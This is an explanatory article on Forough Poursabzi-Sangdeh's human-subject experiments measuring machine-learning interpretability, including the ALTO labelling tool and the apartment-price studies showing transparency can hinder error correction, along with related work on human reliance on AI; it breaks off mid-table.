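# Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh on measuring interpretability with human-subject experiments

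## Her career, her definition of interpretability and her doctoral studies

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh (Microsoft lists her as Forough Poursabzi) is a computer scientist who studies how people behave when they work with machine-learning systems. Much of her research concerns interpretability, or how far people can understand and use a model that makes predictions. In her doctoral thesis, *Design and Empirical Evaluation of Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), she argued that interpretability is "defined by people, not algorithms", and that the way to assess it is to give people the model and measure what they can do with it. She disagreed with the common practice among computer scientists of calling a model interpretable because it is simple or because its workings are open to inspection.

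Poursabzi-Sangdeh earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at the University of Tehran in 2012 and started a doctorate at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2013. Jordan Boyd-Graber advised her until 2017, and Michael J. Paul advised her for the last year. Her CV lists a summer internship in 2017 at Microsoft Research in New York, where she worked under Jennifer Wortman Vaughan on interpretability experiments. She returned as a postdoctoral researcher from 2018 to 2020. In July 2020 she moved to a post in Aether, Microsoft's advisory body on AI ethics. According to her older personal page, she helped teams inside the company adopt responsible-AI practices and worked with its Office of Responsible AI on sensitive uses of AI.

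Her work has since shifted to the psychological risks of AI. She is now a Principal Applied Scientist in the office of Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the company's *Forough Poursabzi* profile says her recent work identifies these risks and turns the research into policy and design guidance for chatbots and AI companions. The abstract for *Psychological Influences of Conversational AI*, an MIT Media Lab seminar scheduled for August 2026 with her as first speaker, lists emotional entanglement, unhealthy dependence, belief that an AI is sentient and "delusional spirals" among the risks. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) give a broader list in *From Lived Experience to Insight*. They surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems and sorted their accounts into 19 AI behaviours and 21 kinds of psychological harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh did not co-write that paper,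 but Jina Suh, who did, works with her on Microsoft's *Psychological influences of AI* project.

Published results from her own part of this work are scarce. Microsoft Research's *Understanding our relationships with AI* (2025) names two researchers on the project, her and Mihaela Vorvoreanu. They interviewed people about moments when an AI felt too real, asking what led to the experience and how they made sense of it. An earlier, postponed version of the seminar, MIT Media Lab's *Psychological Impacts of Conversational AI*, was to include findings on how some people develop delusional beliefs about AI and recover from them. Microsoft's page for the project still listed no publications when it was revised in May 2026, so only her earlier work on interpretability can be examined in detail.

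### Factors that designers set, outcomes that people show

In most of that work, a model is a rule learned from past cases that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. The facts it uses are called input features. A model that predicts apartment prices might use the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The model is clear, or transparent, if the user can see the rule itself, such as how many dollars each extra bathroom adds, and a black-box model if the user sees only the prediction. Her experiments rely on the fact that the same model can be either, depending on what a designer puts on the screen.

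Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on data held out from training. The thesis gives several reasons why that seldom satisfies the people who have to use the model. Health professionals have considered some models too risky for decisions about admitting patients because the models were hard to interpret. Social scientists often want a plausible explanation of behaviour more than a good forecast of it. By 2018 researchers had responded in two main ways. Some built models simple enough to follow by hand, such as scoring systems in which the user adds up a few small numbers. Others kept the complex model and added an explanation afterwards, for instance by fitting a simple rule that imitates the model around one case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh found that very few studies of either approach had checked whether the intended users benefited.

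She argued that interpretability is a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly. Designers can set factors such as the number of input features, the transparency of the model, the visualisations and the user interface. Researchers can measure outcomes in people, such as how well they anticipate the model's predictions, how much they trust it, whether they notice its mistakes and whether they make better decisions with its help. Interpretability is whatever connects these factors to these outcomes. This leads fairly directly to a method of changing one factor, holding everything else constant and measuring the effect on each outcome.

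There is no reason to expect a single interpretability score, because different people need different things from a model. In her example of a loan decision, a regulator who wants to know why the lender rejected one applicant may need a different explanation from a data scientist debugging the system. A design change could also improve one outcome and worsen another, and something like this happened in the apartment-price experiments. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends on the group of people, the task and the outcome in question.

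She studies this question with human-subject experiments, in which researchers assign people at random to different versions of a system and compare what they do. People differ a great deal in skill and in their willingness to rely on a machine, and random assignment spreads those differences roughly evenly across the groups. For the apartment-price experiments, she and her colleagues also pre-registered their hypotheses and planned analyses, publishing them before collecting any data. When a study has several groups and several outcomes, some difference is likely to look convincing by chance, and pre-registration lets readers tell a predicted result from one the researchers noticed afterwards. In a 2020 workshop paper, she and three colleagues argued that human-subject experiments are needed in facial recognition as well.

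### ALTO: helping people label documents

Her first large test of this sort, two years before the thesis, concerned topic models. A topic model takes a collection of unsorted documents and a number of topics, K, and finds recurring groups of words. It gives every word a probability within each topic and estimates the share of each document that belongs to each topic. In a collection of US congressional bills, one topic had "metropolitan", "carrier", "rail", "freight" and "passenger" among its most probable words, and a bill on motorcoach safety was among the documents most strongly tied to it. The model does not name the topic, so a reader has to infer from the words that it is about transport.

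Topic models already had the kind of test she wanted for models in general. Researchers had traditionally scored them by how well they predict the words of unseen documents, which is a poor guide to whether a person can make sense of the topics. In 2009 Chang and colleagues introduced word intrusion, in which people see a topic's top words with one stray word mixed in and try to spot it. Given "metropolitan, carrier, rail, agriculture, freight, passenger", most people will pick out "agriculture", which suggests that the other words are related. Later work found that an automatic score, topic coherence, tracks such human judgements. It is high when a topic's top words tend to appear in the same documents of a reference collection such as Wikipedia. Poursabzi-Sangdeh used coherence to choose the number of topics for her own studies, including 19 for the congressional bills.

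Coherent topics are not necessarily useful. *ALTO* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) uses topics to help people label documents. A text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, learns from documents that people have labelled by hand. Active learning reduces this work by having the classifier select the next document to label, usually the one whose category is most uncertain. But active learning requires an existing set of labels, and an annotator with thousands of unread bills needs an overview of the whole collection to draw up a good set. ALTO, short for Active Learning with Topic Overviews, uses a topic model to provide that overview and active learning to select individual documents for labelling.

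The annotator starts with a screen of 19 topics, each with its 20 most probable words and 20 document titles. The annotator clicks on a title to open the document, then gives it a new label, reuses an earlier one or skips the document. Once two documents have different labels, the system reorders the titles after every new label and scrolls to one suggested document, outlined in red, which the annotator can ignore. After ten labels, the classifier starts proposing labels for other documents, which the annotator can accept or change.

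The suggestion comes from a score that the system computes for each document $d$ within its main topic $k$:

$$U_d = H_d \times \theta_{d,k}$$

The first term, $H_d$, is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability it gives to label $i$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. The second term, $\theta_{d,k}$, is the proportion of the document that belongs to the topic.

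Two invented bills both have transport as their main topic. The classifier splits its probability 50–50 between two labels for the first bill, an entropy of 1 bit, but only 0.3 of the bill belongs to the transport topic, so it scores 0.30. The split for the second is 80–20, an entropy of 0.72 bits, and 0.9 of the bill belongs to the topic, so it scores 0.65. Ordinary active learning would give the annotator the first bill, but ALTO picks the second, because the words and titles displayed around a bill help less when little of the bill belongs to their topic. The system applies the rule within one topic at a time, and it chooses the topic whose documents have the highest median score, so that a few unusual documents don't determine the choice.

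Before recruiting anyone, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues simulated the annotator, using the bills' existing fine-grained categories in place of the labels a person would invent. Active learning without topics made early gains but then fell behind the versions with topics. The researchers did not treat this as a validation of ALTO, because a simulated annotator labels every document with equal ease, while active learning selects the hardest ones, which may slow or confuse a real person.

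Forty annotators, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork, each had up to forty minutes to work with 5,558 bills from the 112th Congress. The study had a 2 × 2 design. Half the annotators saw documents grouped by topic, and half saw a plain list of the same length. Within each half, the system chose its suggestions by active learning for ten annotators and at random for the other ten.

To score the results, the researchers compared the annotators' groupings of the bills with categories that political scientists had refined over many years. They used three measures because each has a known weakness:

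- Purity is the fraction of bills that fall under the most common official category within their user-made label. If ten bills carry the label "farming" and eight are officially agriculture, those eight count. An annotator could get a perfect score by giving every bill its own label.
- The Rand index takes every pair of bills and asks whether the annotator and the official categories agree on keeping the two together or apart.
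- Normalized mutual information measures how much knowing the annotator's label tells one about the official category, on a scale from 0 to 1. It sometimes gives high scores by chance.

After ten minutes the mean scores stood as follows.

| Overview | Choice of suggestions | Purity | Rand index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Active learning (ALTO) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Topics | Random | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
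| List | Active learning | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| List | Random | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

At this point active learning with a plain list was ahead, most visibly on mutual information, and ALTO was level with the group that had neither active learning nor topics. Only the mutual-information result was statistically significant (p = .024). ALTO probably started slowly because people need time to read through the topics before they benefit from them.

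By the end, the order had changed, and annotators with topics scored higher on all three measures than annotators with lists. Active learning beat random choice by a smaller margin. On purity, the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, was 81.0 for the topic overview and 7.2 for active learning. Topics with random suggestions did better than active learning with a list. ALTO, which combines topics with active learning, finished with the highest-quality labels, though the tests supported a benefit from each separately and found no extra gain from combining them.

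A grouping can match the official categories and still have useless labels, so the team also asked crowd workers to vote for the best and worst label on 200 bills. ALTO's labels received the most "best" votes and the fewest "worst" votes. Labels that a program generated without an annotator did at least as well as those from people who worked with a list. Annotators with topics also reported less frustration, 4.2 against 7.3 on a twenty-point scale. That was the only significant difference among six such ratings, and at p = .042 it is weak evidence.

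The result about topics looks solid for this task, and Snagajob, an employment website, adopted ALTO to categorise its job postings. However, the task suited the tool unusually well, because the official categories were broad subjects such as agriculture and health, the kind a topic model tends to find.

### When topics felt helpful and were not

The thesis contains a second document study that removes this advantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh took 10,333 grants made by the US National Science Foundation in 2016 and asked people how much the agency had spent on cybersecurity, on climate change and on the causes of violence. She adapted the questions from ones that members of Congress put to agencies after hearings. Participants marked grants as relevant or irrelevant, a classifier suggested more relevant ones, and a review page totalled the amounts. Everyone had active learning and a search box.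 Ten people also had an overview of 45 topics, and ten had a list.

She expected the topics to make people faster and more accurate, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their final answers, in the time they took or in how many of the experts' relevant grants they included. When she trained a classifier on each participant's markings, the only significant difference was that people who used the list produced more precise results on the climate question (p = .001).

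Yet the people with topics thought they were better off. They rated the task as less mentally demanding, 10.1 against 15 out of 20, and their interface as more helpful, 5.7 against 4.5 out of 7. They gave the topic information itself 6.4 out of 7. Their behavior did differ in one respect. They ran more searches, an average of 1.77 per question against 1.07, and took some of their search terms from the topic words. Judged by a satisfaction survey alone, the topic overview would have looked like a success. This is probably the thesis's best argument for measuring what people do as well as what they report.

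Poursabzi-Sangdeh offered several explanations for the missing benefit. The grants were technical and the participants were not specialists. The familiar search box may have distracted participants from the topics, as may a dialog box that periodically opened with grants to label but showed no topics. Sorting grants into relevant and irrelevant also relies less on an overview of subjects than inventing subject labels does.

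The reference answers were also unreliable. She had built them from the work of four experts, who agreed with one another only a little better than chance, scoring between 0.20 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Their answers on climate spending averaged $265 million, with a standard deviation of $205 million. Much of the spread among ordinary participants came from whether they chose, on the review page, to count the grants that the classifier had added. All four experts had used the version with topics, which if anything should have biased the comparison in favor of the topic group.

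With so much noise and ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. She named a larger sample as one remedy. Her first apartment-price experiment had about 250 people in each condition.

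## Testing whether a transparent model helps people decide

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) reported the apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They tested whether people use a model better when it has few input features and when they can see how it works. They posted a first version in 2018, and the final version covers four experiments with 3,800 people.

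Participants estimated what apartments had sold for with the help of a model's prediction. The researchers picked property prices because many people have thought about buying a home. They recruited members of the US public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

### Changing only the presentation

The most important design decision was to show everyone the same apartments and the same predictions. If the clear model had also been more accurate, nobody could have told whether its clarity or its accuracy changed people's behaviour.

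Participants saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and to a school. The model used either all eight or only bathrooms and floor area, the two most predictive. It was either clear, with the weight of each feature shown on the screen, or a black box, with the weights hidden. This made four groups, and a fifth group worked without a model so that the researchers could check whether having one helped at all. Every group saw all eight facts, so people with a two-feature model had information that the model didn't use.

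Models with different inputs usually make different predictions, so the team built these two to match. They fitted the two-feature model to sales on the Upper West Side of Manhattan from 2013 to 2015, then kept its weights fixed in the eight-feature model while fitting the other six. Both models explain 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and, for the ordinary apartments, used only those for which the two rounded predictions were identical. They also chose apartments with typical prediction errors, from about $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high, because a set of easy apartments would have made the model look more accurate than it was.

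Participants first had to answer a question about how many input features their model used. They then practised on ten apartments. For each, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the sale price themselves and then learned the real price. The test used twelve new apartments and did not reveal their sale prices. For each, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves.

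Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million for an apartment. It predicts $1.2 million, the person's own estimate is $1.1 million, and the apartment really sold for $1.3 million. The researchers calculated three measures from such answers:

- Simulation error, $|m - u_m|$, is the gap between the model's prediction $m$ and the person's guess at that prediction $u_m$. Here it is $200,000.
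- Deviation, $|m - u_a|$, is the gap between the prediction and the person's own estimate of the price $u_a$. Here it is $100,000.
- Prediction error, $|a - u_a|$, is the gap between the actual price $a$ and the person's own estimate. Here it is $200,000.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so a small deviation from its price was usually good. But when the model prices an apartment badly, a small deviation means the person repeated its mistake. In her 2018 thesis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh called low deviation "trust". The final paper refers only to how closely people follow the model, which is more accurate, since a person can reach a similar price without trusting the model.

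### An apartment with too many bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were traps. The main one had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts a fixed $260,000 from every price:

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 without adding any floor area, which is absurd in a home this small. The other six features lower the eight-feature model's price by only about $40,000, so every participant with a model saw a predicted price of $1.5 million.

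The researchers invented this apartment because they couldn't find a real one on which both models made the same large mistake. Because it had no sale price, they could measure whether people moved away from the prediction but not how accurate people's estimates were. The other trap, apartment 11, was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The researchers always showed the two traps last, because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

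The team pre-registered three hypotheses for the first experiment. They expected people to be best at guessing the predictions of the clear two-feature model, and to follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments than they would follow the black-box eight-feature model's. For apartments where the model made a serious error, they predicted that the groups would differ but did not say how. People who understand a model might spot its errors more easily, or they might defer to it more. The researchers suspected that a clear model would help people spot errors.

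### What transparency changed

Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported these averages for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
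| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The results strongly supported the first hypothesis. People with the clear two-feature model were much better at anticipating its predictions than everyone else (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). But they didn't follow those predictions more closely. How far they deviated from the model's predictions differed by only $4,000 from the figure for people with the black-box eight-feature model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so the experiment is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one.

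Transparency made people's estimates worse for the three-bathroom apartment. People with clear models stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with black-box models did (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The clear two-feature group estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's figure, while the other three groups with models averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. All four groups priced the apartment higher than people who had no model.

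The results for apartment 11 are harder to interpret. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates deviated from the model's price (p = 0.379), yet people with clear models made larger errors about the actual price than people with black boxes (p < 0.001). When an estimate falls between the sale price and the model's price, a larger error reduces the deviation by the same amount, so one would expect the two measures to agree.

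Having a model cut people's average error on ordinary apartments from $331,000 to roughly $235,000. Copying every displayed prediction would have reduced it further, to about $165,000, based on the sale prices in the paper's appendix. On apartment 11, however, people without a model were the most accurate.

Manhattan prices could have confused participants from elsewhere, so Experiment 2 repeated the study with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to the US median. This time the team predicted in advance that clear models would make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, so the second result on the three-bathroom apartment is more convincing than the first (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The model's price was now $150,000, and the clear two-feature group's estimates averaged $146,000. The other main results also held. People were best at predicting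 the clear two-feature model's prices (p < 0.001) but followed it no more closely than the black-box eight-feature model (p = 0.626).

In Experiment 1, people with the clear two-feature model said they were more confident in its predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers had made no prediction about confidence, and the difference was not significant in Experiment 2.

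### Asking for people's own estimates first

Deviation cannot distinguish someone who changed their mind because of the model from someone who already agreed with it. Experiment 3 therefore used weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people take advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's estimate before seeing the prediction and $u_2$ is the estimate afterwards. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million and two people both finish at $1.1 million, so each deviates from the prediction by $100,000. The first person started at $800,000 and moved $300,000 of the $400,000 gap to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.75. The second started at $1.1 million and did not move, which gives a weight of 0.

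In a pilot, the team collected these numbers one apartment at a time. Participants gave an estimate, saw the model and its prediction, and then gave a revised estimate. This spoiled the measurement, because people with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions than those of the other groups, before they had seen the prediction for that apartment (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). In a draft of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) suggested that these participants had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them to new ones.

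For example, someone who has learned the formula might price an 800-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $890,000, then see the model's rounded prediction of $900,000 and find no reason to change their answer. Their weight of advice would be 0, although they took their whole method from the model. Because this happened mostly in one group, comparing the groups would have been misleading. In her thesis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh had treated the same shift as another possible measure of trust in the model. The final paper treats it as a threat to the experiment's validity, though learning a good rule from a clear model may well be useful in itself.

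The researchers solved this by collecting first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning the model or telling participants that they could revise. The 1,000 people in Experiment 3 then went through the apartments again with the model's predictions beside their own first estimates. To keep the session short, the researchers no longer asked them to guess what the model would predict. They also dropped the no-model group, since everyone began without a model. In its place, they added a fifth group that saw what the black-box eight-feature group saw, but with the label "Human Expert" instead of "Model". The label did not significantly affect deviation or weight of advice.

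The planned comparison between the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model again found no significant difference in deviation (p = 0.384) or weight of advice (p = 0.205). But that comparison uses only two of the four groups. The statistical tables in the draft by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also compare both clear groups with both black-box groups, and there people gave clear models more weight (p = 0.0013). The average weight was 0.64 in each clear group and as low as 0.55 in one of the black-box groups. In Experiment 1, the same broader comparison had found that people followed clear models slightly less closely than black-box models on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). The team had not pre-registered the broader comparison in either experiment, and the opposite results give no reason to expect a consistent effect. Still, "no difference" slightly overstates the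 result of Experiment 3.

More surprisingly, people with clear models were no worse than the others at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.847), although they had been worse in the first two experiments.

### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for this. The first is information overload. People looking at a clear model's weights and sums may overlook an odd fact about the apartment. In Experiment 3, everyone had already priced each apartment without seeing a model, which gave them a better chance to notice the three bathrooms.

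The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their own guess at the model's prediction when they made their final estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed its prediction well, so for the three-bathroom apartment their anchor was far too high. Those with black boxes apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout and guessed lower, which happened to give them a more sensible anchor. In Experiment 3, participants instead saw their own first estimate, made without the model.

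Experiment 4 tested this account with 800 new people. They did not guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half of them also saw a red message on the trap apartments that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. All participants had the two-feature model, either clear or black-box, because the number of input features had not seemed to matter much for catching mistakes. The two traps were the original apartment and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, with a normal apartment between them. The researchers now measured deviation with its sign, $u_a - m$, to distinguish downward corrections from upward errors.

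Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected the model's prices for both apartments less than people with the black box did (p < 0.001 for each). The message helped people correct both prices (p < 0.001 for each). Among those who saw it, the gap between the two models disappeared for the original apartment (p = 0.996). For the 350-square-foot apartment, a smaller gap in the same direction remained but was not statistically significant (p = 0.101).

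Anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation, because the harm came back when no such guess was on the screen. Overload fits the results better, but the message doesn't test it in isolation, because it prompted people to act on the odd layout as well as notice it. Some participants may have seen the three bathrooms from the start and assumed that the model's prediction was better than their own, and the message could have changed their minds too.

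The team also went back to the first two experiments and found that people with the clear eight-feature model, who had the most information on their screens, were the worst of the four groups with a model at anticipating its predictions. They also followed it least closely and made the largest errors. This fits the overload account, but the researchers had not predicted it and singled out this group only after looking at the plots. In Experiment 1, the largest difference between any two of these groups was $129,000 in simulation error and about $16,000 in prediction error, or roughly 1% of the average price. Showing people all eight weights seems to have left them worse at anticipating the model than showing them none, while hardly affecting the quality of their final estimates.

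### Advice for designers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues drew three suggestions from the experiments, which they said still needed testing.

Their first suggestion is to warn users when a case is unusual, perhaps with a second model trained to detect outliers. Experiment 4 supports this most directly, but the researchers wrote its warnings for apartments they had designed to be unusual. A real detector would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones.

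They also recommend asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction, or even the model. The main evidence is the traps in Experiment 3, but that experiment differed from the first two in other ways, including a shorter practice phase of three apartments, so it does not isolate the effect of asking first.

Finally, the researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks to see them, though none of the four experiments gave participants that option. The workings are still worth keeping available, because the researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights, which made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

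## What the experiments show and how far they apply

The apartment-price experiments give good evidence about a fairly narrow situation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one type of model, a linear formula, on one task, with members of the public. They warned that results might differ for other types of model, for expert users, or in fields such as medicine and hiring.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues also questioned whether their two models were fair examples of a simple and a complex model. Participants given the two-feature model could see six other features that it ignored, and they may have thought it too crude to rely on. They might have judged it differently if they had known that adding those features would not make it more accurate. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms,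 and participants could easily have taken this for a mistake. The experiments therefore partly compare these particular formulas, not just the number of features.

The evidence on catching mistakes is limited because it comes from only three apartments, two of them invented. In all three, the model set the price too high because of extra bathrooms. With thousands of participants, similar people would very likely react the same way to the same apartments, but the experiments don't show how they would react to a price that is too low or to a less visible error. Participants were also paid a flat $1.00 to $2.50 regardless of how good their estimates were, so they had much less reason to study the model than someone buying a home.

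Transparency still has uses, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not conclude that designers should give up on it. Policymakers may insist on seeing that a sentencing model does not use race or a proxy for it. Field workers who apply a rule by hand need one that is easy to follow, and the clear two-feature model was the easiest to predict. Developers can look for faults by reading the weights, as the researchers did when they designed cases that the model would get wrong.

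People may also be more willing to adopt a simple model, though the experiments didn't measure this. Greater adoption could matter more than any difference between the groups, because having any model made people much more accurate on ordinary apartments. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as a key factor in persuading people to use a model in practice.

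### Whether behaviour should define interpretability

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrote that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for transparent models mostly on grounds that do not depend on how lay users behave.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to keeping a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that agreed perfectly would make the black box unnecessary.

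Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$), and some of these errors change bail decisions. On data from Broward County in Florida, a three-line rule based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

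Rudin also argued that being able to read a model helps people improve it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly. She suggested a rule against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

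The apartment experiments could not have detected most of these benefits. Every group saw the same predictions, so the experiments could not measure any gain from developers reading a model and improving it. They also compared a visible formula with a hidden one, so they didn't test the added explanations that Rudin criticized.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors can accept much of this, since their own list of goals includes auditing and debugging. They reply that these are separate goals and that researchers should test whether a design meets each one. If transparency helps with audits, an auditor who sees a transparent model should notice a proxy for race, and researchers can test that with real auditors.

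Rudin argued that if COMPAS were transparent, a judge could see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. People with the clear two-feature model could likewise see that it ignored the number of bedrooms, yet in the first two experiments they corrected its worst mistake less than people with a black box did. Judges may well do better than online workers, but that would need to be tested.

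Accountability is harder to fit into her definition. A defendant may be entitled to see the rule behind a bail decision even if seeing it helps nobody make a better estimate. Measuring people's behaviour seems the right way to test whether a model helps them do something, but not the right way to judge every reason for publishing how the model works.

### The cost of testing on people

A more practical objection is that experiments on people are slow and expensive. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) pointed out that researchers therefore test only a few explanation methods, often picked because they are popular, and proposed screening methods with simulated users before testing them on people.

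A simulated user is a machine-learning model that receives the same information as a participant, such as the facts of a case and an explanation. It trains on examples with known answers and then answers new ones. Its accuracy shows how much useful information the explanation contains. Chen and colleagues tested simulated users on three tasks: guessing a model's prediction, saying whether a change to one input would raise the prediction, and detecting faulty training data. When simulated users did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar difference.

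They intended the method to inform human studies, not replace them. Because it leaves out cognitive biases, it can't answer the main question in the apartment experiments. Too many numbers on the screen would not make a simulated user overlook a third bathroom, so the method would probably have missed the harm from transparency.

The objection that human experiments cost too much is also weaker than it sounds when the participants are laypeople. At the stated rates, payments to participants in the four apartment experiments totaled about $7,300, not counting platform fees or the researchers' time. Experiments with doctors or judges would cost far more, so simulated users could be most useful there for deciding what to test.

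### What later studies found

The paper most clearly influenced *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* by Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020). They also treated interpretability as something researchers cannot measure directly, and tested whether the apartment findings carried over to a similar task. Their 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw bar charts of the most important input features in two models of Airbnb prices and had to choose the model that would be more accurate in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so there was a right answer.

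Some participants received a placebo, a chart of random numbers. On one version of the data, they chose correctly 60.2% of the time, apparently because many picked the model with the lower displayed error. Without this group for comparison, a similar score from people given a useless explanation would have looked like evidence that the explanation helped.

The results agree only partly with the apartment experiments. With other factors held constant, the charts from the simplest model worked best, but they worked worst, at 46.7% correct, when the data included extra, mostly categorical inputs. The number of input features on the chart had no detectable effect (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). This is consistent with the finding that people predict a clear two-feature model best, because predicting a model and judging its accuracy are different tasks, but it suggests that success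 at the first is a poor guide to success at the second.

Larger reviews support the broader finding that people do better with a model but would often do even better by copying its answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The experiments varied enormously, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

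Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared AI predictions with and without explanations, which is closer to the comparison between clear and black-box models. Across 27 articles on classification tasks, explanations improved task performance only slightly, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

An average effect can also be small because opposing effects offset each other. In an experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), explanations directly reduced the harm from consulting an AI but raised trust in it and shifted responsibility onto it, which increased the harm.

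The pessimistic reading may not hold when participants get feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its interval included zero. None of the studies had assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference.

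The apartment experiments revealed sale prices during practice but not during the test. The practice apartments included none of the unusual ones that the model misprices, so participants had little chance to learn that it overvalues bathrooms. An experiment that revealed the price after each of several such apartments would show whether a clear model helps people learn its weaknesses faster. The present evidence that transparency does harm applies best to people meeting an unusual case for the first time.

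*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method that collects human and AI judgements independently and then combines them. This was more accurate than showing people AI advice and explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It raised dermatologists' accuracy by 3 percentage points, while explanations didn't improve their accuracy beyond what the AI's advice alone achieved. The independent method did worse on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance. These results support getting a person's judgement before they see the AI's advice, but the suggestion from the apartment experiments was to let the same person revise their judgement afterwards.

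Explanations did not improve accuracy even when people had first answered on their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered before any AI help, again after seeing a prediction, and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

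### Explanations and language-model errors

With language models, "explanation" usually means the supporting text after an answer, which may not reflect how the model reached that answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text helps people notice wrong answers. The design has much in common with that of the apartment experiments, which Wortman Vaughan also worked on. Kim's team pre-registered the study, prepared every response in advance and varied what people saw alongside the same answer.

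Each of 308 US adults answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The percentages below are for participants' own final answers.

| What Theta gave | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
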